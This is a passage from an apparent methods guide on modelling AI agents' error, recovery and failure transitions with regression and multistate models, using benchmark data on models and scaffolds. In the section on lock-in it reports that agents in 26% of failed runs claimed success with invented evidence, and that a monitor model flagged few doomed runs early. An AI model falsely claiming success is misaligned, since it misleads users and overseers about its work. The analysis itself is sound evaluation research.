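Because agents act in discrete steps, an analyst can instead model the next state directly. From the error state, a run has three possible next states: working, failed, or still in error. A multinomial logit compares each of the two exits with staying put:

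$$\ln\frac{r}{1-r-f} = a_r + b_r x, \qquad \ln\frac{f}{1-r-f} = a_f + b_f x.$$

A second pair of equations covers steps that begin in the working state. Muenz and Rubinstein published a version for two-state sequences in *Biometrics* in 1985, and medical researchers now use the method routinely. *Latent transition analysis for longitudinal studies of post-acute infection syndromes* models each row of its transition matrix this way because it keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1. The Poisson model can give probabilities above 1. For example, if A recovered with probability 0.4 per step on an easy type of task, a ratio of 3.0 would give B a probability of 1.2.

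The multinomial fit gives the same probabilities for A and B as the Poisson fit, but its recovery ratio is 4.0 because it compares the odds of recovering against staying in error. Those odds are 0.10/0.80 = 0.125 for A and 0.30/0.60 = 0.50 for B. A continuous-time model gives a ratio of about 3.4, between the multinomial ratio and the Poisson ratio of 3.0. A run of A's stays in error with probability 0.80 per step, so its total exit rate is $-\ln 0.80 = 0.223$. Half of its exits are recoveries, so its recovery rate is 0.112. B's total exit rate is $-\ln 0.60 = 0.511$, and three quarters of its exits are recoveries, so its recovery rate is 0.383.

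| Measure of recovery | A | B | Ratio | Ratio if each step held two actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per step | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Continuous-time rate | 0.112 | 0.383 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Odds against staying in error | 0.125 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 4.7 |

The last column shows the ratios if a scaffold logs A's and B's actions in pairs, assuming that a run doesn't recover and err again within one pair. Only the continuous-time ratio stays the same, so it is the right one when steps differ in length or when the analyst measures exposure in tokens or minutes. The ratio of 3.0 is right when every step is one action and the question is what share of steps in error end in recovery. It is also the right one to use with the formula for $P$, which uses probabilities per step. The 4.0 is correct as a coefficient of the multinomial model, and an analyst needs it to calculate that model's predictions,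 but it does not mean that B recovers four times as often.

The choice matters for failure too. B's chance of failing from error is the same as A's, 0.10 per step, but its odds of failing against staying in error are a third higher because B stays in error less often. For error onset, which is rarer, the three ratios are closer together, at 2.0, 2.1 and 2.1. *Discrete-Time*, a chapter on survival models, explains that the odds approach the rate as steps get shorter and an event in any one step becomes less likely. The chapter also recommends the complementary log-log link for ordinary yes-or-no regressions, because its coefficients give rate ratios, as in a continuous-time model. With recovery as the event, that link gives 3.4 for B, and a plain logistic regression gives 3.9.

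### Sharing one coefficient across moves

Separate coefficients for every move are the safest choice when there is enough data. An analyst may instead want several moves to share a coefficient, either to get by with less data or to test an explanation. The analyst then stacks the four moves in one table, with a column that names the move, and fits a single regression. Each move keeps its own baseline. A covariate gets a separate term for each move if its effect may differ between them, and a single term if the effect is shared. Carstensen and Plummer (2011), in *Using Lexis Objects for Multi-State Models in R*, describe tools for arranging multi-state data so that several rates can share parameters.

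The regression can test whether two scaffolds differ only in what they log as a step. If they do, all four rates should differ by the same factor. A and B have equal steps at risk, and B made 250 moves to A's 150, so the best shared ratio is 1.67. A likelihood-ratio test compares this fit with one that has a separate ratio for each rate. The test statistic, twice the difference in log-likelihood, is 17.9. The shared model has three fewer coefficients, so if it were correct, the statistic would exceed 7.8 only one time in twenty. A different step length alone therefore can't explain the difference between A and B.

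Medical examples differ on whether transitions should share covariate effects. Jackson tried a model in which donor age and diagnosis each had one effect on both worsening moves and another on all three routes to death. A model with separate effects for each transition fitted much better, with a statistic of 60.1 for six extra coefficients. In *msm models with covariates*, on the same patients, a diagnosis of ischaemic heart disease multiplied the rate of artery disease by 1.53 and the rate of death without it by 1.49. Giving these two transitions one shared ratio lowered the AIC from 3945 to 3943. The notes still favour separate ratios if the disease affects the two risks through different mechanisms, since the similar size could be a coincidence. The same caution applies to a scaffold that reduces error onset and failure by similar amounts.

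Some models share coefficients across transitions without making it obvious. *Mild Cognitive Impairment* uses a chain of multinomial regressions in which a covariate has the same effect on the next state whatever the prior state. If a model of agents did this, a covariate that doubled the odds of entering the error state would also double the odds of remaining there. But compared with A, B has 2.1 times the odds of moving from working into error and only a quarter of the odds of staying in error rather than recovering. The model would estimate a single odds ratio for both and describe neither well.

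### Checking whether a ratio holds throughout a run

A rate ratio of 3.0 could mean that B recovers three times as fast as A throughout, or that B recovers much faster at first and later no faster than A. Both the number of steps since the run began and the number since the current error began matter here. The second usually matters more for recovery, because the wide spread of recovery times in Duan and colleagues' data suggests that the baseline rate falls as an error gets older.

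The piecewise model allows the baseline rate to change by dividing time into intervals, each with its own rate. Rodríguez recommends narrow intervals where the rate changes quickly and wide ones where it changes slowly. In his example, four intervals approximate a smoothly declining risk so closely that the two survival curves are indistinguishable. For recovery, each of the first few steps after an error might be its own interval, with wider intervals after that.

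To test the ratio, the analyst then lets it differ between intervals. Suppose A's and B's steps in error divide like this:

| Steps since the error began | A, recoveries / steps | B, recoveries / steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 9 / 90 | 56 / 160 | 3.5 |
| 3 or more | 16 / 160 | 19 / 90 | 2.1 |

The totals are the same as before, but B's advantage now looks larger in the early steps. The early ratio is 1.7 times the late one, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 4.4, so 100 recoveries are too few to tell whether the advantage shrinks. With this little data, finding no significant change is poor evidence that a ratio is constant, so an analyst should report the interval for the change along with the test.

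Using a separate baseline for each period but a single ratio lowers the overall estimate from 3.0 to 2.7. Part of the original ratio came from a difference in timing, because 160 of B's 250 steps in error fall in the early period, when recovery is quicker on average, compared with 90 of A's.

A simpler test replaces the intervals with a straight line. Rodríguez describes Cox's original version, in which the log of the ratio at time $t$ is $\beta + \gamma t$ and testing $\gamma = 0$ checks for a steady trend. The test adds only one coefficient, which suits small samples, but it can miss a ratio that rises and then falls.

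The same table structure allows covariates to change during a run. If an agent's context passes some length at step 12, its row splits into one for the steps before and one for the steps after. Each row must use only covariate values that were available at the time. The total number of tokens in a run, for example, depends on how long the run lasted, so using it to predict an early recovery would mean predicting the outcome partly from itself. Rodríguez suggests lagging averages to avoid this.

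### Intervals that respect repeated steps

The likelihood multiplies the probabilities of individual steps as if they were independent observations. If the rates and covariates are right, this is valid even for many steps from the same run, because the product is the probability of the whole run. *Transitions Between Compensated Work Disability, Joblessness, and Self-Sufficiency*, which follows people who were jobless in 1995, uses this argument to treat each person's repeated observations as independent.

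The argument fails when something the covariates leave out raises or lowers the rates throughout a run or task. Five runs at a task with a misleading error message will probably all be slow to recover, but an ordinary interval would be calculated as if they were independent. There is also some sign of dependence within runs, since Duan and colleagues found that agents recovered more often from repeats of an error they had already corrected.

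A clustered standard error allows for this. For a rate $\hat\lambda$ estimated from $D$ moves in all, let cluster $g$ have $D_g$ moves and $T_g$ steps at risk. The variance of the log rate is then

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\ln\hat\lambda) = \frac{\sum_g (D_g - \hat\lambda T_g)^2}{D^2}.$$

Each bracket is the difference between the number of moves in a cluster and the number expected from its steps at risk. If moves occur independently, the squared differences add up to about $D$ and the variance is the usual $1/D$. If recoveries bunch in some clusters, the sum and the variance are larger. If the sum were twice as large for both agents, the interval for the recovery ratio would widen from 1.9–4.7 to 1.6–5.7.

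When several agents attempt the same tasks, as with Zhao and colleagues' 89 tasks, the task is the natural choice of cluster, because clustering by run would not account for the difficulty shared by runs of the same task. The formula tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are only a handful of clusters.

The bootstrap is an alternative that works better for comparing agents. The analyst draws tasks at random with replacement, keeps every agent's runs at each task drawn, refits the model, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting ratios form the interval. Keeping A's and B's runs at a task together matters because a task that is hard for both agents affects both rates, and the effect largely cancels out of their ratio.

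According to the package manual, *Multi-State Markov and Hidden Markov Models in Continuous Time* (Jackson, 2024), the built-in bootstrap in msm instead resamples pairs of successive observations for ordinary models, and whole series only for hidden or censored ones. Resampling pairs breaks runs apart and removes the dependence that the interval is supposed to reflect, so for agent logs it is better to write the bootstrap loop by hand. The hierarchical model's random effects for tasks are another way to allow for this dependence.

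### Which software to use

If the logs record every step, ordinary regression software is enough, with R's `glm` for the Poisson version and any multinomial logit routine for the discrete one. Even a large collection of logs can be fitted in seconds once steps with the same covariates are merged. The function *mod.Lexis* in the R package Epi fits rates directly from events and time at risk. By default it fits one model to the transitions into every final state, and its documentation includes the remark "how wise is that??" For agents, this default would merge passes with failures, so the analyst must specify which transition to model.

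The msm package is useful when the state is known only at some steps, for instance because annotators labelled every fifth one, since it allows for unobserved moves in between. It puts the transition rates in a matrix $Q$ and computes the probabilities over a time $t$ from the matrix exponential $\exp(tQ)$. For example, Jackson estimated that patients without artery disease developed the mild form at a rate of 0.128 per year. The chance that such a patient had mild disease exactly one year later was lower, at 8.8%, because some who developed it had recovered, got worse or died by then. The chance of severe disease was 1.5%, although the model allows no direct move from none to severe.

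If the logs are complete, the analyst should specify in msm that the transition times are exact. Otherwise, msm will allow for unobserved errors and recoveries between steps when there were none. According to the package manual, with exact times and constant rates, the maximum-likelihood estimate of each rate is the number of transitions divided by the time at risk. msm and a Poisson regression therefore give the same estimates.

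For a baseline of any shape, Jackson points to another R package, mstate, which fits Cox-type models to each transition. *Replicate a Cox model using Poisson regression* splits patients' follow-up at every event time and gets the same estimates from Poisson regression as from a Cox model. With ten coarse intervals, the ratio for the oldest age group differed by only about 2% between the two methods.

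Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *AIM*, replace the repeated fitting with a neural network trained on simulated data. It produces estimates in milliseconds, 154 to 2,308 times as fast as the usual fit for states observed at intervals. They simulate only processes that never return to an earlier state, and they verify a key condition of their proof only for those processes. An agent that recovers does return to an earlier state, so the method would need new tests before anyone used it on agent runs.

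### A step-level regression on agents

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* applies part of this method to AI agents at scale. It adapts the marshmallow test, in which children choose between one treat now and two later. At each of 20 steps, an agent could wait or claim a reward of 1, which ended the run. Agents that waited to the end received 2.

The experiment crossed four factors. Agents acted alone or saw what other agents did. They had a child, adult or senior persona, or none. They were described as craving the treat, liking it or feeling neutral about it, or their feeling was not stated. They either could or had to use a tool for asking themselves questions. Eight AI models went through all 64 combinations, in a total of 84,540 runs. About one run in six ended with a claim.

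The logistic regression has one row for each step up to the claim, about 1.4 million in total. It fits a separate baseline for each step number, plus coefficients for the conditions and the AI model. It gives odds ratios for claiming at a step, given that the agent has not claimed earlier.

| Comparison | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Child persona, against adult | 8.65 |
| Senior persona, against adult | 5.60 |
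| No age given, against adult | 0.90 |
| Likes the treat, against craves it | 0.45 |
| Neutral, against craves it | 0.26 |
| No feeling given, against craves it | 0.24 |
| Self-questioning compulsory, against optional | 1.10 |
| Alone, against seeing others | 0.99 |

All of these are statistically significant except the last. Every AI model was tested in every condition, so the persona effects can't come from some models having had easier conditions. The odds ratios overstate the change in probability when claims are common. If an adult persona had a 2% chance of claiming at some step, an odds ratio of 8.65 would raise it to 15%, or 7.5 times as high.

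The bigger problem is that the regression gives every AI model the same baseline and lets them differ only by a constant factor in the odds at every step, but the study's plots show three different shapes. GPT-4o-mini's risk stayed low almost throughout, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's was concentrated in the first two or three steps, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose once early and again near the end. No constant factor turns one of these curves into another. Letting each AI model's effect vary with the step would fix this and show how much its odds ratio changes over a run. The paper also groups the models inconsistently, placing Qwen3-235B among the steady models in one part and among the early claimers in another.

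Pooling also hides how unevenly the AI models contribute. Of the 13,780 claims whose stated reasons the researchers classified, 4,545 came from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 15 from GPT-4o-mini. The ratio of 8.65 for child personas therefore largely reflects the models that claim often, and the regression has no terms to test whether it holds for the others.

The significance tests also warrant some caution. Agents that saw each other's choices could influence one another, so the standard errors should be clustered by group, but the paper describes no clustering. Each AI model ran about 165 times in each condition on the same prompt template. That many runs can establish an effect as small as the 1.10 for compulsory self-questioning, but only for that wording of the instructions.

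The researchers caution that the task involves no replanning or open-ended tool use and doesn't stand in for real deployment. An agent also can't undo a claim, because claiming the treat ends the run. To estimate recovery with the same regression, they would need a version in which an agent could return the treat and go on waiting, and a second set of rows for the steps between the claim and the return.

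## Separating the effects of model, scaffold, tools and task type

The ratios for B against A compare whole agents, so splitting one between the model and the scaffold requires logs in which the two vary separately. Published results often lack such logs. If a leaderboard lists one model only under its maker's scaffold and a rival only under a different one, a difference in their recovery rates could come from the model or the scaffold.

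### Which pairs of model and scaffold the logs must contain

Suppose that the effects add on the log scale, so that model $m$ under scaffold $s$ makes a given move at rate $\lambda_{ms}$, with

$$\ln\lambda_{ms}=\alpha+\mu_m+\sigma_s.$$

Suppose model 1 under scaffold 1 recovers at a rate of 0.20 per step in error, and model 2 under scaffold 2 at 0.10. The ratio of 2 could come from the models alone, from the scaffolds alone, or from a combination such as a model ratio of 6 multiplied by a scaffold ratio of one third. These explanations fit equally well, and more runs by the same two agents would not separate them. The software's output may also obscure the problem. R's `glm` drops one of the two covariates, reports its coefficient as missing and attributes the whole ratio to the other. The order of the terms in the formula determines which one it keeps.

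A crossed design, in which every model runs under every scaffold, solves the problem. An incomplete design can also work if shared models and scaffolds connect it. Take four invented agents with 25 recoveries each:

| Model | Scaffold | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.05 |

Models 1 and 3 never share a scaffold, but each shares one with model 2. Model 1 recovers twice as fast as model 2 under scaffold 1, and model 2 recovers three times as fast as model 3 under scaffold 2, so model 1 recovers six times as fast as model 3. Model 2 also gives the ratio between the scaffolds, 1.5. The indirect comparison of models 1 and 3 is less precise than a direct one because the variances of the two comparisons behind it add up. The 95% interval for the ratio of 6 runs from 2.7 to 13.1, whereas it would have run from 3.4 to 10.4 if models 1 and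 3 had shared a scaffold. The indirect comparison also depends on additivity in both of those comparisons. If model 2 recovered faster under scaffold 2 than additivity predicts, the ratio between models 1 and 3 would be too high by the same factor.

A drawing with a dot for each model and each scaffold, and a line for each model-scaffold pair in the logs, shows whether a design is connected. If the lines join all the dots into one piece, the additive model has a unique solution. If the drawing falls into two pieces, the data cannot support any comparison between a model in one piece and a model in the other. Error onset and recovery need separate checks, because a pair with no recoveries counts as a missing line for the recovery rate even if it has many error onsets.

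Individual leaderboards are often disconnected. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) used public results from four coding benchmarks. On two of them, SWE-bench Pro and the optimisation benchmark GSO, every model ran under the same scaffold, so neither benchmark alone could be used to compare scaffolds. Whole agents rarely appeared on more than one leaderboard, but individual models and scaffolds often did, and these overlaps made it possible to fit all four benchmarks together.

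### Nine coefficients or twenty-one

With seven models and three scaffolds, the additive formula has 9 numbers for each move, made up of a baseline, six model ratios and two scaffold ratios. Giving every model-scaffold pair its own rate takes 21 numbers. The 12 extra numbers are interactions, the factors by which a pair's rate departs from the product of the baseline, its model ratio and its scaffold ratio. Over the four moves, the additive formula has 36 numbers and the formula with interactions has 84.

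Nine pairs are also the fewest that can connect seven models and three scaffolds. With exactly nine, the additive formula would fit perfectly whether or not it was true, so checking additivity requires more pairs.

Zhao and colleagues have data on all 21 model-scaffold pairs from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks in isolated containers. Running all 240 tasks with every pair would have given 5,040 runs, but only 3,843 finished normally. They kept the 89 tasks that all the pairs covered. Excluding 75 failed executions left 1,794 runs, or about 85 per pair. About 71% came from earlier public releases, and the team produced the rest under the same protocol. Restricting the data to 89 tasks balances the grid, but those tasks aren't a random sample. If one scaffold crashes on long tasks, those tasks are dropped for every scaffold.

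The seven models in the table below date from 2025. Their pass rates are an outdated guide to current agents, but the table is still useful for studying how model and scaffold effects combine.

| Model | MiniSWE | OpenHands | Terminus2 | Gain from MiniSWE to Terminus2, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34% | 45% | 39% | 5 (−9 to 19) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 35% | 40% | 5 (−10 to 20) |
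| Devstral 2 | 36% | 31% | 41% | 5 (−10 to 20) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27% | 35% | 43% | 16 (2 to 30) |
| Kimi K2 | 33% | 31% | 33% | 0 (−14 to 14) |
| Qwen3 Coder | 29% | 31% | 29% | 0 (−14 to 14) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 30% | 40% | 21 (8 to 34) |

Gemini's pass rate more than doubled from MiniSWE to Terminus2, while Qwen's did not change. Gemini's gain was 21 points larger than Qwen's, with an interval from 2 to 40 that assumes 85 independent runs per model-scaffold pair. Taken alone, this looks like an interaction between model and scaffold.

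However, Gemini and Qwen are the two extremes among seven models, and chance alone produces some spread. A fairer check is to fit the additive formula to the log-odds of all 21 pass rates and measure the total misfit. The misfit statistic is about 11. If there were no interactions, it would average 12 and exceed 21 only one time in twenty, so this test gives no evidence of interactions. There is better evidence for an average scaffold effect. Pass rates averaged 30% under MiniSWE and 38% under Terminus2, and the interval for that difference runs from 2 to 13 points.

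The test is probably too cautious because all the pairs attempted the same tasks. Differences in difficulty would largely cancel in a task-by-task comparison, but the published percentages aren't detailed enough to make one. A regression on individual runs that includes task as a variable could find interactions that can't be seen in the percentages.

### When errors became final

For each of the 1,184 failed runs, Zhao and colleagues marked three steps: the decisive error, the lock-in, after which the run did not correctly recover, and the first visible sign of trouble. The medians were steps 7, 12 and 16. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked each failed run and decided the final labels. The annotators agreed closely (kappa 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label). The decisive error was labeled in hindsight, so these data give no recovery rate, but they show how long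 an agent had to recover.

Lock-in usually follows the decisive error almost immediately. In 39% of failed runs, both fell on the same step, and the median gap was one step. The gap was at least three steps in 44% of the runs and more than ten in 20%. From these figures, the chance of lock-in is 39% at the step of the error, about 15% per step over the next two steps, and about 9% per step after that. Errors that are not locked in within the first few steps become final more slowly, which is another reason to use a baseline that changes with the age of the error.

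Successful recoveries took a median of five steps. Zhao and colleagues compare this with 12 steps for failed recoveries, but the 12 must include steps after lock-in, since the median gap between an error and lock-in was one step. If the rates of recovery and lock-in were constant, both outcomes would take equally long on average. The difference between five steps and one suggests that the errors that led to failure were mostly of a different kind from those that agents recovered from. A scaffold has little opportunity to correct the errors that led to failure, so it can help mainly by preventing them.

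A monitor inside the scaffold would not have helped much either. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the first part of each of 600 runs, without knowing the outcome, and judge whether the run was already past lock-in. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught at most 28.8% of the locked-in runs and flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before lock-in.

Agents' behavior after lock-in affects comparisons between scaffolds. Only 18% of failed runs stopped soon afterwards. Another 24% kept trying to fix the wrong problem for a median of 21 more steps, and these runs account for 39% of all the steps wasted after lock-in. In 26% of failed runs the agent claimed success with invented evidence, usually from lock-in onward. If an analyst counts steps after lock-in as time in error, a scaffold that lets a doomed run continue will seem to recover more slowly than one that ends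 it early.

Scaffolds may also change the kind of error. Misuse of information the agent already had caused 57% of Claude's failures under OpenHands and 80% under Terminus2. Zhao and colleagues do not report recovery by model or scaffold.

### Additive models of success

Ge and colleagues tested additivity directly, by predicting the results of pairs that their model had never seen. They started from item response theory, which exam boards use to score candidates on questions of unequal difficulty. Each agent has an ability, each task $j$ has a difficulty $\beta_j$, and the log-odds of a pass are the ability minus the difficulty. Ge and colleagues split the ability into a part $\theta_m$ for the language model and a part $\theta_s$ for the scaffold:

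$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\theta_m+\theta_s-\beta_j.$$

They then held out agents whose model and scaffold each appeared elsewhere in the data, but never together. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pass received a higher predicted probability of passing than a randomly chosen failure.

| Prediction for unseen pairs | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
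| How often other agents solved the task | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Model ability plus scaffold ability | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Standard method trained on all the results | 0.949 | 0.935 |

The additive model's AUC is close to the upper limit, but AUC is a weak test of additivity. Tasks differ so much in difficulty that even a prediction that ignores the agent scores about 0.85. When Ge and colleagues replaced the sum of the two abilities with the larger one, the AUC on held-out results fell only from 0.939 to 0.937. Because AUC barely distinguishes these two formulas, it will not detect moderate interactions.

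Their estimates of ability are more informative. For 30 held-out agents on SWE-bench Verified, the sum of model and scaffold abilities missed the agent's full-benchmark ability by 0.79 on average. If an agent is predicted to pass a task half the time, an error of that size means its true chance is 31% or 69%. Some of the error comes from estimating the model and scaffold abilities from few other agents, but interactions between model and scaffold may well account for the rest. Ge and colleagues warn that additivity may break down as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds.

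Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested a larger grid with newer models in *Harness-Bench*. They ran ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, under seven scaffolds on 274 general office and software tasks, once per task. Each run's score is the weighted share of the required parts that pass automatic checks, and a breach of a safety rule reduces it to zero. Yao and colleagues measured the interaction between a model and a scaffold as the difference between the pair's average score and the score predicted from the model's average and the scaffold's average.

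Most of these interactions are a few points, but one is much larger. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 52.8 over the seven scaffolds, and the scaffold Goose averaged 62.5 over the ten models, so the additive prediction for Qwen under Goose is 50.3. The actual score was 25.9, which is 24.4 points lower. Kimi K3 under Claude Code scored 7.0 points below its prediction.

Interactions measured this way depend on which agents are in the grid. GLM-5.3-Flash under Goose came out 4.6 points above its prediction when the grid included all ten models, but only 1.9 points above when Qwen was left out. Qwen's bad result lowers Goose's average, so every other model under Goose seems better than expected. Analysts who report interactions should therefore list the models in the grid or compare pairs directly with a fixed reference pair.

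### An interaction in pass rates need not be one in recovery rates

These studies model success, but the regression models rates, and effects that add for one need not add for the other. From the formula for the pass probability, the odds of passing are

$$\frac{P}{1-P}=\frac{s}{e(1-c)}=\frac{s}{e}\cdot\frac{r+f}{f}.$$

Suppose that two models both have $s=e$ and $f=0.10$, but one recovers at 0.02 per step and the other at 0.40. A new scaffold doubles both recovery rates and changes nothing else. The first model's pass rate rises from 55% to 58% and the second's from 83% to 90%. The odds of passing increase by a factor of 1.17 for the first model and 1.8 for the second, so a regression with additive abilities on the log-odds scale would need an interaction term. A regression on the log recovery rates needs no interaction term because the scaffold multiplies both rates by 2. The first model's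 pass rate rises only slightly because that model still recovers from few of its errors.

Effects on different moves can also cancel. A scaffold could halve error onset for one model and double $r+f$ for another by speeding up recovery, yet add the same amount to both models' abilities. The ability decomposition is useful for choosing which agents to run and predicting pass rates, but each of the four moves needs its own model and scaffold terms.

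### Evidence that scaffolds change recovery itself

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) isolates the effect of how a scaffold reports a failed tool call to the model. The study used 60 invented scenarios, such as looking up a flight or a parcel, and gave the model the same failure in three forms. The error either stayed in the tool's reply, stayed there with one sentence of guidance added, or was removed from the history and reported in the user's message with the same guidance. The correct next action was to repeat the call if the error was temporary, and to stop and tell the user if it was permanent. The table gives the share of correct next actions.

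| Model | Temporary: tool reply | Temporary: tool reply with guidance | Temporary: note with guidance | Permanent: tool reply | Permanent: note with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 43% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% | 23% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
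| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 98% | 100% | 2% | 0% |

Every model received identical errors, so neither task difficulty nor the number of earlier mistakes can explain the differences between models. Model and scaffold also interact. One added sentence tripled the retry rate of two Qwen models, raised that of a third, Qwen2.5-7B, only slightly, and left Llama's unchanged. A single scaffold ratio for "adds guidance" would describe none of these models well.

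Removing the failed call made one larger model much worse at stopping after a permanent error. Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly in 95% of cases when the error stayed in the tool reply, but in only 2% when the note replaced the failed call. It stopped correctly in 100% of cases when the call stayed in the history and the note was added in a new user message. Averaged over the models, keeping the call and adding the note scored 3.9 points higher than replacing the call among the smaller models and 5.3 points higher among the larger ones. Two Llama models accounted for this difference, which was about zero in both groups without them.

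The effect carried over to complete tasks on one benchmark but not on a second. On ToolMaze, which makes tools fail on purpose, Woo and colleagues switched the new form on and off inside the same software. With a temporary fault, the new form raised the pass rate of three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from 2.7% to 28.3%, and that of two larger models from 45% to 55%. Without a fault, the rates hardly changed (61% to 60% and 83% to 86%, respectively). A scaffold feature that raises the recovery rate without affecting error onset should produce this pattern. On the second benchmark, Loud/Quiet, the new form made no measurable difference, perhaps because a run there spans several turns and the note affects only one step.

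These figures measure the next action, which comes one stage before recovery, and stopping after a permanent error is correct but is not a recovery. Pooling temporary and permanent errors would give Llama-3.1-8B credit for repeating calls that could never work. Woo and colleagues tested only open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters and ran them without random sampling, so the size of the effect in the strongest current models is unknown.

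Harness-Bench, which covers stronger models, sampled 5,600 general runs, 80 from each pair, and used GPT-5.6 Luna to label the errors in them. On 100 of the runs, these labels matched those of two human annotators 97% to 98% of the time. The agents recovered from 655 of 729 tool errors, or 90%.

Tool errors occurred in 171 of Goose's 800 sampled runs, compared with an average of 87 for each of the other six scaffolds. Agents under Goose recovered from 164 of their 175 tool errors (94%), compared with 491 of 554 (89%) under the other scaffolds. By these counts, Goose's weakness with tools is that errors occur more often, and recovery is no worse. The recovery counts for each model under Goose, from 6 out of 6 for GPT-5.6 Terra to 40 out of 41 for Qwen, are too small to show whether models differ.

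Qwen recovered from 40 of 41 tool errors under Goose but still had the worst average score in the grid. In one task, on recovering a certificate system, it named the wrong tool in its reasoning and then called the same tool again. It eventually read the file it needed, but it never wrote a plan, and six required outputs were missing at the end. The run was still in error under the four-state definition, even though the tool error was over. Agents also recovered far less often from other kinds of error, at 15% for neglected evidence or requirements and under 1% for faulty verification. The recovery rate for tool errors therefore overstates how often whole runs recover.

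The sample limits comparisons between pairs in two ways. The labels give recovered shares but not the number of steps in error, so recovery rates can't be calculated from them. Yao and colleagues chose 20 runs with full marks and 60 without for each pair, whatever its real success rate. This makes strong and weak agents look more alike, since recovery affects which runs get full marks. They kept each run's probability of selection, so a weighted analysis could correct for this selection.

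### Coding tools and task categories

Qwen performed poorly under Goose because of the tool set. Goose had a shell and a tool for reading images but, unlike OpenCode, no tool for reading text files. In 261 inspected runs under each scaffold, Qwen called unavailable tools 69 times under Goose and never under OpenCode. Of those 69 calls, 68 were for a file reader. Other models used the shell to read files and had no comparable drop in performance.

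The obvious covariate is a column that is 1 if a file reader is available and 0 otherwise. But if Goose never has one and OpenCode always does, the scaffold columns already contain this information, and the regression cannot separate the effect of the file reader from that of the scaffold. The best solution is to run Goose both with and without a file reader. Otherwise the analyst can leave tools out and interpret each scaffold ratio as including the effect of its tools, or replace the scaffold columns with tool columns. Replacing them assumes that scaffolds with the same tools are otherwise alike. With seven scaffolds, the regression can include at most six tool columns, and using all six leaves no way to test that assumption.

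A separate column for each tool is usually better than one category for each combination. Five optional tools need five coefficients, whereas their 32 possible combinations would need 31. Each column should record whether the tool was available at that step, not whether the agent used it, because the agent's choice of tool is part of the behaviour that the regression is meant to explain. If agents use the debugger only when they are badly stuck, a column for debugger use will make debuggers look harmful.

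Zhao and colleagues' 89 tasks fall into 16 exclusive categories, with fewer than six tasks per category on average. An estimate for such a small category mostly reflects the particular tasks in it rather than the task type. Merging small categories is safer before looking at the results, because analysts who merge them afterwards might choose a grouping that favors some agent.

Harness-Bench also has overlapping tags for what a task demands, such as error recovery, managing state or staying within a safety boundary. Each tag becomes its own yes-or-no column in the regression, and its ratio compares tasks with and without the tag when the other tags are equal. Yao and colleagues attached the "verification" tag to 236 of the 274 tasks and "context management" to only 12, so the first ratio depends on the 38 tasks without the tag and the second on the 12 with it. All the tasks carry a tag for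 multi-step work, so no regression can separate its effect from the baseline.

### When to add interactions

The number of recoveries limits how precisely interactions can be estimated. At least 430 of Zhao and colleagues' successful runs recovered from an error, which is about 20 per model-scaffold pair. The interaction between two models and two scaffolds compares four pairs, so its variance on the log scale is 4/20, and its 95% interval extends by a factor of 2.4 in each direction. An interaction that doubled the recovery rate would usually go undetected, and detecting it with 80% power would require about 65 recoveries per pair. The ratio between two scaffolds in the additive model is more precise because it draws on all seven models, or about 140 recoveries per scaffold, and its interval extends by a factor of 1.26.

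Given these numbers, it makes sense to start with the additive model and add interactions where there is a reason to expect one. The missing file reader is a good reason to let the effect of Goose on error onset differ for Qwen. The results of Woo and colleagues justify testing interactions between model and scaffold in the recovery rate before testing them in the other rates. With seven models, three scaffolds and the five task categories from the earlier count, the additive model has 13 coefficients per move. Allowing every pair of factors to interact raises that to 57, and giving every combination its own rate raises it to 105.

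Interactions among model, scaffold and task type need particular caution. On the 71 Harness-Bench tasks tagged for error recovery, the share of tasks on which Gemma 4 received full marks was 8.5 percentage points higher under OpenCode than under Goose, but on the other 203 tasks it was 7.4 points lower. These differences amount to six and 15 tasks, and each agent attempted each task once, so the reversal is not strong evidence for matching scaffolds to tasks.

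Predicting results on new tasks is a better test of the interaction between model and scaffold than checking significance on tasks already used. Yao and colleagues chose scaffolds using some of the tasks and measured results on the rest, keeping tasks with the same grading template together so that near-copies could not inflate the gain. Choosing a separate scaffold for each model, instead of one for all, raised the share of tasks with full marks by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points but changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points in either direction. The interactions were large enough to matter for completing tasks fully, but they gave no advantage in average quality, even though Qwen failed badly under Goose.

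The same test works for transition rates. The analyst fits the regression with and without interactions on some of the tasks, then compares the likelihood that each version assigns to the transitions in the remaining tasks. If the interactions improve prediction only on the tasks used for fitting, they describe noise. The analyst can also include all 21 pairs and shrink the poorly supported interactions toward zero instead of keeping or dropping interactions outright. A hierarchical model does this automatically.

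## Estimating recovery rates from few events with a hierarchical Bayesian model

A hierarchical model estimates the rates of many agents together, and the variation among those rates determines how much weight each agent's own data gets. It is most useful for the recovery rate, which is usually estimated from the fewest events.

### Why the best agents supply the least data

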